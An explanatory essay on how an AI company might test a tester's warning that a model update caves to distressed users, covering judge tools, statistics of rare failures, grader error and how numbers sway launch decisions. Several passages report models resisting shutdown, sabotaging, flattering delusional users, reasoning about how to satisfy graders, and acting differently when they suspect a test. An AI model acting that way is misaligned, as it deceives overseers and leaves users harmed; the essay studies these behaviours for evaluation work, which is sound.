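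A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. Suppose people score three transcripts 3, 7 and 9, and the judge scores them 1, 5 and 7. The order is identical, so the correlation is 1, but people would count two failures and the judge only one. The researchers therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, an average of only three or four each, so a company can't assume that the judge will recognise a behaviour its own tester has just described.

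The researchers also tested whether Bloom could tell an altered model from an ordinary one. They instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. These were strong, deliberate alterations, so the test doesn't show that Bloom would detect a slight difference between two versions of a chatbot.

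The choice of simulated user also affected the results. One altered model grew more energetic as a conversation went on. It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points higher when other models did. A company testing for a gradual change could therefore miss it if its simulated user is poor at drawing it out.

### Results on 16 models and the limits of Bloom

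Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. One behaviour was delusional sycophancy, or validating and worsening a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. According to Anthropic, the elicitation rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For self-preservation, or resisting shutdown and replacement, the rate was 10% for Opus 4.5 but 85% for Opus 4.1, a slightly older model from the same company. The other two behaviours were favouring itself when asked to judge impartially and carrying out hidden sabotage when instructed to.

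Claude models did best overall in a test that Anthropic designed and a Claude model graded. Simple favouritism can't fully explain this, because the judge, Opus 4.1, gave itself that 85%. The newest Claude models were also among the few that repeatedly showed signs of knowing they were being tested, so some of their low rates may be due to extra caution when observed. This could also distort a launch comparison if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one. In Anthropic's most realistic test, Sonnet 5 said it suspected it was being tested in 6% of conversations, significantly more than earlier models.

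The sycophancy conversations in this benchmark lasted five turns, but the tester saw the model give in only after the twentieth turn. A benchmark score of 0% would therefore be irrelevant to the tester's warning.

Gupta and colleagues list other limits. Bloom is poorly suited to checking mathematical answers or computer code, because the judge may not be able to verify them. It generates new conversations on every run, so it can't change a single word while holding everything else constant, although it does offer fixed prompts for one-turn tests. It also simulates its users, so it can show a model talking a user into resigning but can't measure the harm the tester fears, because no real person loses a job.

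The rollout model is meant to provoke the behaviour, so an elicitation rate of 50% doesn't imply that half of real users would encounter it. The results also depend on the settings. In the study of self-favouring, adding one example transcript raised the rate, and changing how much reasoning the testing model did altered the ranking of some of the tested models. Gupta and colleagues therefore say that anyone who cites a Bloom result should publish the seed with it.

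Petri, an earlier Anthropic tool, explores a model's behaviour more broadly. It can rewind a conversation to try another approach or write the start of the model's reply, and it flags transcripts for people to read. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. In the example, the tester has already found the behaviour, so the company needs Bloom or a similar tool.

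### Criteria that change during grading

The hardest part of building the test is that people often change their minds about what counts as a failure once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The practitioners graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the program kept the checks that best matched their grades. Most of the practitioners judged how well a language model had picked out the names of people and things in 100 tweets.

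Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had started with the rule that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of it was. One of these two also said twice that they had given a bad grade to stay consistent with their earlier grades, not because they thought the output was bad. The study was small, with sessions of little more than an hour, but the task was far simpler than judging whether a chatbot has given in to someone in distress.

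More time might not have settled the criteria. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see students' mistakes, and to courts, whose standards develop with new cases. If criteria depend partly on the outputs, nobody can define them fully before reading some outputs.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes, both in people and in language models that proposed criteria. It raises the question of how much such changes reflect better understanding and how much they reflect the particular outputs someone happened to see. The difference matters in a launch test. A tester who notices that the model can also give in by changing the subject has learned something about the fault. But a tester who has read 30 conversations in which the model gives in may start to find this normal and excuse the milder cases.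 Someone who wants the launch to go ahead could also keep narrowing the definition until few failures remain.

A company can let the definition change at first and then freeze it. The tester and a colleague would grade a first batch from both versions, without knowing which is which, and revise the wording as they go. They would then grade a fresh batch using the final wording and report only those results, with a note of what they changed. None of these studies tested this procedure, but researchers in other fields use similar safeguards to avoid fitting a rule to the cases that suggested it.

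A test can become unreliable even after its definition is settled. *PromptOps* (2026) describes judge drift, in which an automatic judge stays the same but its grades gradually stop matching people's because the cases have changed. Users may start bringing different problems, or the company may change its policy. A company that reuses the test for its next update should therefore ask people to check the grades again.

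### Finding differences automatically

If the interview had failed and the tester could still say only that the model felt off, software might have suggested what had changed. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for differences in manner between two models. A language model reads both models' answers to a small sample of prompts and proposes scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two judge models then decide which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if its verdict depends on the order, the system counts that verdict as a tie. The system discards scales on which the judges rarely agree or the models barely differ, then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart.

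In one comparison, VibeCheck found that Meta's Llama 3 was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Using the differences it found, Dunlap and colleagues correctly predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but which answer a user preferred only 61% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time. A ready-made list of ten common differences predicted preferences about as well, so searching for new differences mainly helped to tell the models apart.

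Dunlap and colleagues also compared their method's findings with those of 200 people who had studied how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. The method found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. The researchers suspect that the GPT model proposing the differences failed to detect a weakness common to GPT models. A human tester is less likely to miss a weakness for that reason.

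More recently, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. One, similar to VibeCheck, used language models to describe differences. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The two methods performed about equally well, but the language models' descriptions were easier to use. For example, the first method found that one model used tables to organise information, while the second found more "pipe" and "hyphen" characters.

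The methods revealed changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google hadn't documented. The preview version put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and had a less conversational tone. The GPT-4o testers reported roughly this kind of change before they could identify the problem as sycophancy.

Both methods failed to detect that another model had been trained to assume its users were women. The assumption rarely affected its answers to the study's 1,000 everyday prompts. Those prompts would probably also fail to reveal a model that gives in only to distressed users after a long conversation. Kempf and colleagues recommend choosing prompts to suit the suspected behaviour and don't consider the methods ready to be used alone as a safety audit. In the example, the company could replay the tester's conversations on the old version, run the comparison on both sets of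 logs, and ask the tester whether any of the listed differences matches the feeling.

### Observations that companies followed up

The clearest published case of a casual observation becoming a measurement comes from OpenAI. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

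OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis looked at which users were seeing the word. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, mentions were therefore far more common with that personality than without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 78 times

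This led OpenAI to a reward signal that had favoured creature metaphors during training. An average over all users had hidden how strongly the habit depended on one setting, just as an average over all conversations could hide what happens to upset users. Anyone can count mentions of goblins, but the tester in the example needs a grader who can recognise when a model has given in.

System cards also report what people notice informally, though it can be hard to tell what the developer did with those observations. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists complaints from people who tried the model before release, including mild sycophancy and a strange habit of telling users to go to bed. It adds that some of the feedback was inconsistent with its measurements, but doesn't say which.

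A measurement can also seem to contradict a tester because it measured something else. Some of those people found Opus 4.8 overconfident about facts, yet the model showed a tenfold improvement over its predecessor on a test of overconfidence. Anthropic lists that test among its checks on how diligently the model investigates problems, so both findings may be right.

The same card describes an informal observation that Anthropic partly quantified. While reviewing several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, researchers noticed that it speculated more than its predecessors about how its work would be graded. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic had only anecdotal evidence about earlier models, so it did not measure how much the behaviour had increased.

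Anthropic also asked another Claude model to compare a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. According to that model's review, this trend had caused the most internal concern, and no test specifically checked whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic is well staffed and took the observation seriously, but it released the model without a targeted evaluation, and it agreed that it would ideally have had better measurements.

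### Two tests of the example warning

Suppose the company in the example asks two engineers to test whether the update encourages rash decisions. One writes 200 standalone questions from a cheerful user, such as "I'm so done with my job! Should I quit tonight and go travelling?" The other writes long conversations with a distressed user.

| | Cheerful questions | Distressed conversations |
|---|---|---|
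| User's mood | Excited | Upset, and increasingly so |
| Length | One turn | 30 turns |
| User's response to advice | None | Rejects it without giving a new reason |
| What the grader reads | One reply | The advice early and late in the conversation |
| A failure | The reply contains no warning | The model abandons its earlier warning |

The cheerful questions are quicker to write, run and grade, and each version gets the same wording. Both versions would probably pass, because in the tester's log the new version suggested waiting until morning at the start of the conversation and changed its advice only at turn 23. A slide that reported "rash decisions: 99% passed" would seem to answer the dissent, even though the test covered nothing the tester saw.

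For the distressed conversations, the engineer chooses ten decisions, such as resigning, moving out or lending a friend all their savings. Each decision appears in five scenarios with different users, and running the 50 scenarios on two versions of the model produces 100 conversations. In half of the scenarios, the user describes how upset they are but doesn't plead for approval. This addresses the product manager's objection that any model would have given in to such an insistent tester.

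The engineer also runs 20 added comparison scenarios on both versions. In ten, the user stays calm for all 30 turns, which helps show whether length alone causes the problem. In the other ten, the upset user eventually gives a good new reason, so the model should change its advice. If the judge marks those changes as failures, it is penalising any change of mind.

Before running the full set, the tester reads a few trial conversations. If the simulated user calms down by turn ten or sounds nothing like a person in distress, the engineer has to rewrite its instructions.

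### Fitting the test into five days

Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design, refine and run their four benchmarks, but they had built the tool. A team using it for the first time might need about three days for one behaviour. On the first day, the tester and the engineer would agree on the definition, write the scenarios and read trial conversations. On the second, they would correct the simulated user, run both versions and have the judge grade the results. On the third, they would check the grades and write up the findings.

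People's reading time is likely to be a tighter limit than computing time, because the conversations can run in parallel. If each turn contains about 180 words, a 30-turn conversation has 5,400. At 240 words a minute, reading 20 of them takes:

20 × (5,400 ÷ 240) = 450 minutes, or 7.5 hours

The tester would therefore need a full working day to check 20 conversations, while a colleague read the same ones. If they changed the definition late on the third day, the judge could regrade everything quickly, but they would need most of another day to check a new batch themselves.

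With five days left, the test fits only if the company starts it soon after the interview. By then the tester can describe the behaviour and the conditions, which is all the engineer needs to begin. The pre-mortem, the panel and the dissent can go ahead in the meantime. If the company waits until the dissent has been filed and answered, it may have only two days left for a test that takes three, and the engineer will be tempted to use the cheerful questions.

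## What the result of a targeted evaluation can settle

Until the engineer runs the test, the only count in the example comes from the tester, who saw the new version give in during three of 40 conversations. That is a rate of 7.5%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20%, and intervals calculated this way include the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the true rate were 1.6%, the tester would have had only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more cases, and if it were 20%, about the same chance of seeing three or fewer.

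The interval accounts for chance, but not for how the tester chose the conversations. Another 400 chosen the same way would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the rate among users.

The usual formula for error bars works badly with so few cases. For the tester's count it gives:

7.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 40) = 7.5% ± 8.2%

The lower end of this range is below zero, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the usual formula tends to understate the uncertainty. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 2.6% to 20%. The usual formula does worst when a test finds no cases, because it then gives 0% ± 0%, as if the behaviour could never happen.

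### When no case appears

Suppose the engineer runs 300 conversations and the new version never gives in. If the true rate is p, each conversation has a 1 − p chance of being clean, and all 300 are clean with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we can ask at what rate a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

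For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. This is the rule of three: if none of n trials shows the event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30, as a reminder to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero.

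The 1% limit applies only to the kind of conversation the engineer tested. If all 300 prompts were cheerful one-line questions, the model could still fail more often in other conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models show a rare behaviour, using far too many computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the prompts.

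The rule also assumes the trials are independent. If the engineer runs each of the 50 scenarios six times, the six runs may tend to have the same result. If they always do, the 300 conversations provide only as much evidence as 50, and the limit is 6% instead of 1%.

A small test can easily miss a rare behaviour. If the model gives in once in 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one case in 300 is:

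1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

The engineer would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The table gives this chance for other rates and sample sizes.

| Conversations tested | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

A rate of one in 1,000 sounds low, but over ten million conversations it means 10,000 cases.

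In the example, the company also has to reconcile a clean result with what the tester saw. If the true rate were 1%, a tester would have less than a 1% chance of seeing three or more cases in 40 conversations. The tester may have been unlucky, but it is more natural to suspect that the engineer's conversations differ from the tester's in some way that matters. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people should combine a count of zero with whatever else they know. They also warn against using a cautious upper limit in later calculations. A manager who multiplied 1% by the number of users would be treating the highest plausible rate as the expected one.

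### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test for

A company might manage 3,000 long conversations before a launch, but not ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate from a small test what would happen with many more prompts. Their method uses the elicitation probability, which is the share of replies that show the behaviour when the model answers the same prompt many times. Unlike Bloom's elicitation rate, it describes a single prompt. A prompt that seems safe on the first try may have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many more prompts produce a harmful reply if researchers keep repeating them.

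Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each prompt in the test, keep the ten highest, and convert each of these probabilities, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, the highest scores should often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line and extend it.

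A simplified version with two points shows how the forecast grows. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. The tenth-highest indicates how bad the worst of 100 prompts would typically be. As powers of ten, the two probabilities are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of prompts rose tenfold. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again at each further step:

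| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻² = 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·³³ = 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹ = 13% |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, then used a small set of prompts to forecast the worst one in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% across all the set sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

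The forecast assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test used, but Jones and colleagues note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it. The result also depends heavily on which ten prompts scored highest, and the researchers never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the method as particularly suited to predicting when rare failures will appear at scale, and offers a different method for precisely estimating the probability of a single rare event.

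Most of these experiments used single prompts, whereas a 30-turn conversation with a simulated user goes differently each time. The engineer could still use repetition by cutting off the tester's log just after the user's message in turn 26, where the model offered to write the resignation letter, and having each version write the next reply 100 times. If the new version offers the letter in 60 replies and the old version in five, the company has learned in an hour that the new version is more likely to make the offer at that point, which the full test may take three days to show.

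### Errors by the grader

An automated grader can make a low rate almost unreadable. It can miss real failures, and it can also flag good conversations by mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good conversations it flags. Suppose that the old version gives in during 1% of conversations and the new one during 2%, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. The measured rates are:

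new version: 0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.74%

old version: 0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.87%

The update has doubled the actual rate, but the measured rate has risen by only about a fifth, and most of the conversations the grader flagged are false alarms. The problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. A team at Pinterest (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculated in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

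Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can undo the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the new version, this gives (4.74% − 3%) ÷ 0.87, or 2%. But the company has to estimate the error rates from hand-graded conversations, and the tester in the example has time to read only about 20. Even if the grader flagged none of 20 good conversations, its false positive rate could be as high as 14%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the interval to ten percentage points took about 200 hand-graded cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

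When a behaviour is rare, it may be easier for a person to read every conversation the grader flagged. If the grader flags 14 of 300, reading them takes a little over five hours. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the grader missed.

An automated grader can miss many faults. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for food and drink. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The language model that graded the conversations had often described such problems in its comments, but nobody had connected those comments to the pass-or-fail check. The grader was worst at faults that appear only when someone compares several turns, which is the kind of fault the tester reported. Zhang and colleagues add that a correction can't recover the true rate from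 a measured rate of zero. They work for a start-up and studied only its own product, so other graders may do much better.

### "The test found nothing, so the concern is closed"

Someone at the launch meeting may make this argument after a clean test. It is valid only if four things are true:

- The test measured what the tester meant.
- It covered the conditions in which the tester saw the behaviour.
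- It was large enough.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in use.

The company can check whether the test measured the behavior that worried the tester by running the grader on the tester's three original logs. If the grader passes them, it doesn't detect that behavior, and its results on 300 new conversations can't show whether the model has the problem.

Covering the right conditions is hard, because even prompts taken from real failures can miss a change in a model's behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared results on such prompts with failure rates in real use after four releases in the GPT-5 series. None of the four models failed on the selected prompts for extremist content, but in real use the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

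Williams and colleagues propose taking real conversations with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Such a sample includes upset users about as often as they occur, without anyone having to think of them. The method predicted rates fairly well across 20 kinds of misbehaviour but made some large errors. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 32.1. Its predicted rate for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search was 21 times too low. Because the new model writes only the last reply, the method might also miss a fault that builds up over several of its replies, as the one in the example may.

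Whether a test was large enough depends on the harm. If the new version never gave in during 50 conversations with upset users, its rate could still be about 6%. With the figures assumed earlier, 20,000 such conversations a week and one rash step for every 1,000 times the model gives in, a rate of 6% means:

20,000 × 0.06 × 0.001 = 1.2 people a week

The figure was ten at the 50% rate the tester saw. Fifty conversations may therefore be enough if the harm is a lost job, but not if it is a suicide.

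A model may behave differently in tests than in real use if it can tell them apart. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 judged at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations to be tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

A clean result can still be informative when some of these conditions are in doubt. The tester put the likelihood that the update caused the behaviour at 55%. Suppose that the long, distressed conversations would reveal the problem 80% of the time if it is real and would give a false alarm 5% of the time if it isn't. After a clean result, the likelihood is:

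(0.55 × 0.20) ÷ (0.55 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.95) = 20%

The cheerful questions might produce a failure 5% of the time whether or not the concern is real. If so, a clean result on them leaves the likelihood that the concern is real unchanged at 55%.

### Agreeing in advance how to read the result

No test satisfies all four conditions beyond doubt, so a tester can always find a reason to reject a clean result. The tester might say that the simulated users weren't upset enough, or that the conversations should have lasted 40 turns. Such an objection may be correct, but if the tester would raise one after any clean result, testing can't help the people deciding on the launch, and they will probably ignore the tester after a few such warnings. A product manager can be just as stubborn, dismissing every failure as something no real user would provoke.

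Before the test runs, the tester and the person responsible for the launch should each write down which result would change their mind. At that point, neither knows whom a strict definition or a low threshold will favour. If either can't name such a result, the company learns this before spending three days on the test.

Williams and colleagues did something similar when they registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 and the rules for scoring them before looking at the outcomes. One prediction was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They listed the assumptions that a clean result would depend on: a sample of about 700,000 replies, no more than ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and an audit that would catch anything appearing at least ten times. The rule of three alone would have given a limit about seven times lower, but it holds only if reviewers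 notice every case.

They also improved their method after the model's release but before seeing the outcomes, and corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One correction strengthened the competing method, and the evidence that theirs was better became much weaker (p = 0.047 instead of 0.006). They advise against treating their method's advantage as confirmed. Because the original plan was on record, readers can see what changed and when. But the study was about forecasts, and it doesn't show that such a plan would settle a dispute over a launch.

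In the example, the engineer will run 50 distressed scenarios on each version. The tester and the product manager agree on the following:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The new version gives in at most two more times than the old one | The tester withdraws the dissent |
| Three to seven more times | They recommend launching to a small share of users while people read long conversations |
| At least eight more times | The product manager recommends a delay |
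| The simulated users calm down, or the grader passes the tester's original logs | Neither side may cite the result |

They chose eight because a gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose only the new version gives in on ten scenarios, and only the old one gives in on two. If the update had made no difference, each of those 12 scenarios would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of ten to two or wider in that direction would then happen about 2% of the time. The tester also accepts that a test of 50 scenarios could miss a small increase.

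They also need to agree on what happens if the test isn't finished by the launch date. Without a rule, the launch would probably go ahead, so anyone who wanted to launch would have little reason to speed up the test.

### Once the test becomes routine

If the test works, the company will probably add it to the checks that every update has to pass, and its result will become another launch metric. A pass will then show that the old fault hasn't returned in these 50 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues call automated grading a "regression floor" because it can catch the return of a known problem but can't replace people who read conversations.

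Tests built from past failures may also predict the next model's behaviour poorly. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half from one model to the next. Prompts that had made earlier models misbehave correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of the 13 cases, about as often as guessing would. Their own method was right in 12. Developers can make the problem worse by training a model on the scenarios or repeatedly adjusting it until it passes. The company could slow this down by withholding some scenarios from the developers and regularly replacing the others.

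A routine pass could also make the next warning easier to dismiss. A year later, another tester might say that the model feels off with upset users and be told that it already passed the test for that. The company can guard against this by recording what the test covered, for example "No case in 50 conversations of 30 turns with an upset user, so the rate is probably below 6%." The new tester could then see whether anyone has tried a conversation like theirs.

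## Words or numbers in front of decision-makers

At a launch meeting, A/B results usually come as numbers and testers' warnings as descriptions. Experiments on other kinds of choices suggest that this difference in form can change a decision, even when the description is as informative as the number.

### How numbers sway a trade-off

When each of two options is better in one respect, people tend to favour the one that does better on whichever attribute is shown as a number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) call this effect quantification fixation in *Does counting change what counts?*. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Twenty showed the effect, and the other tested a rival explanation.

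In the first experiment, 1,000 online workers imagined choosing between two hotels. One cost $100 a night and had a rating of three out of five, and the other cost $400 and had a rating of five. Half of the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Of those who saw numerical ratings, 52% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33% of those who saw numerical prices. The table gives the same comparison for all eight main experiments.

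| Option | Participants | Chose it when its advantage was a number | Chose it when its drawback was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating but a higher price | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with a better management grade but a worse calculus grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site that is better connected but less sustainable | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance but less likely to stay | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% |
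| Worker with a better maths score but a worse score for judging angles | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with better finances but a weaker culture, chosen in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity, chosen by a national sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Park project with more benefit but less efficiency | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% |

Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages, was 0.38 for the hotels, 0.25 for the worker and 0.62 for the national sample. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

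The experiment on promoting an employee is the most useful for a launch decision, because another 1,000 people saw both attributes in the same form. The employee who was more likely to advance was chosen by 28% when everything was in numbers and 33% when everything was in words, a difference that chance could explain. The large shifts appeared only when one attribute was in numbers and the other was in words. The instructions defined "almost certain" as 95% and "likely" as 70%, so participants didn't have to guess what the words meant.

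A company could therefore reduce the bias by describing the A/B result in words too, such as "users slightly preferred the new version". Doing so would lose some accuracy, as happens when forecasters round their estimates into broad categories.

Chang and colleagues think numbers have this effect mainly because they are easy to compare. Anyone can see at once that 75/100 is more than 25/100. When the researchers replaced these scores for the park projects with the equivalent but awkward 51/68 and 23/92, people no longer favoured the project that did better on the numerical attribute.

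The bias was stronger in people who said they were comfortable with numbers, while actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. That is a bad sign for AI companies, where the people who approve launches are probably very comfortable with numbers. Lambert considers trusting measurements over a gut check central to being a researcher or engineer. He adds that having so many measurements of a model makes it easy to think they are complete enough and to give too little weight to everything else.

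The experiments are a limited guide to launch decisions. In tasks that involved a manager, online workers imagined being one and spent a few minutes on a choice with little at stake. The same research team ran all 21 experiments. When the team tried to repeat the charity experiment through Facebook and Instagram ads, it recruited only 236 of the planned 1,000 people. The gap was similar (48% against 36%) but not statistically significant.

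The descriptions in the experiments were also more informative than most warnings. Three stars out of five means the same as a rating of 3.0, but "it feels off" has no numerical equivalent, so a vague warning is probably at a greater disadvantage than the experiments suggest. However, Chang and colleagues suspect that people may resist relying on numbers in moral decisions. Managers might do so when warned that a model encourages suicide, though the researchers did not test this.

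### Stories and statistics in memory

In the hotel and charity experiments, people had all the information in front of them as they chose. A manager who hears about a warning on Monday and decides on Tuesday has to remember it. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, compared how long people's beliefs are influenced by stories, which describe individual cases, and by statistics, which summarise many cases. Statistics changed beliefs more at first, but their average effect faded by 73% over one day, while the effect of stories faded by only 32%.

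Suppose that a statistic moves a manager's estimate of a risk by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 12. If both fade at these average rates, the effects that remain a day later are:

statistic: 20 × (1 − 0.73) = 5.4 points

story: 12 × (1 − 0.32) = 8.2 points

The story now has the larger effect. At these rates, this would happen whenever the story's initial effect was more than 40% of the statistic's (0.27 ÷ 0.68).

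An earlier version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, from 2022, attributes the gap mainly to interference. People are less likely to confuse a story with other things they have heard because it has less in common with them. Percentages in a launch review are easy to mix up, but few people would confuse a chatbot's offer to write a resignation letter with anything else discussed in the meeting.

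This finding is compatible with the experiments on quantification fixation. Numbers influence people more than stories do while the numbers are in view, but stories have more influence once people must rely on memory. At most launch meetings, the A/B result is on a slide, so nobody has to remember it. A tester who wants managers to weigh a story against that result should put the story on the slide too, rather than rely on them to remember a conversation from the day before.

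A memorable story can also mislead. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs formed after false stories than after false quantitative information, even though those beliefs were further from what a rational person would conclude. The effect also appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them. In the example, managers may remember the resignation letter but forget that the tester had only six relevant conversations.

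### The case for turning a warning into a number

The argument for conversion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who approve a launch have to compare the warning with the update's measured benefits.
2. They can't make that comparison if the warning has no scale.
3. When they can't compare the two, the measured benefits win by default.
4. The warning therefore needs a number.

The experiments on quantification fixation and the GPT-4o launch both support the claim that decision-makers tend to favor measured benefits. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, read OpenAI's post-mortem and concluded that the company's biggest mistake was apparently to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the "vibe checks". Lambert thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its evaluations. If he is right, better measurement would have helped.

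Managers who launch despite a warning are acting as if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, even if they refuse to give figures. An explicit estimate at least gives colleagues something to question. It also gives the company some protection against unfounded unease, because a precise prediction can be shown to be wrong.

The main objection is that some decisions don't require a comparison. A company can set a blocking criterion, a condition that a model must meet however great its benefits are. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, offers the analogy that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. Under such a rule, managers only have to decide whether the model has met the condition, without expressing the value of better coding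 and the harm of bad advice in the same units.

The analogy with car brakes works less well when a failure is rare or mild. Every make of car has some brake failures, so someone has to decide how many are too many, weighing safety against other things. Managers would have to set a similar threshold for flattery, since almost every chatbot flatters someone occasionally. This is still better than weighing flattery against other things when they approve a particular launch, because they would set the threshold without a favourable A/B result in front of them.

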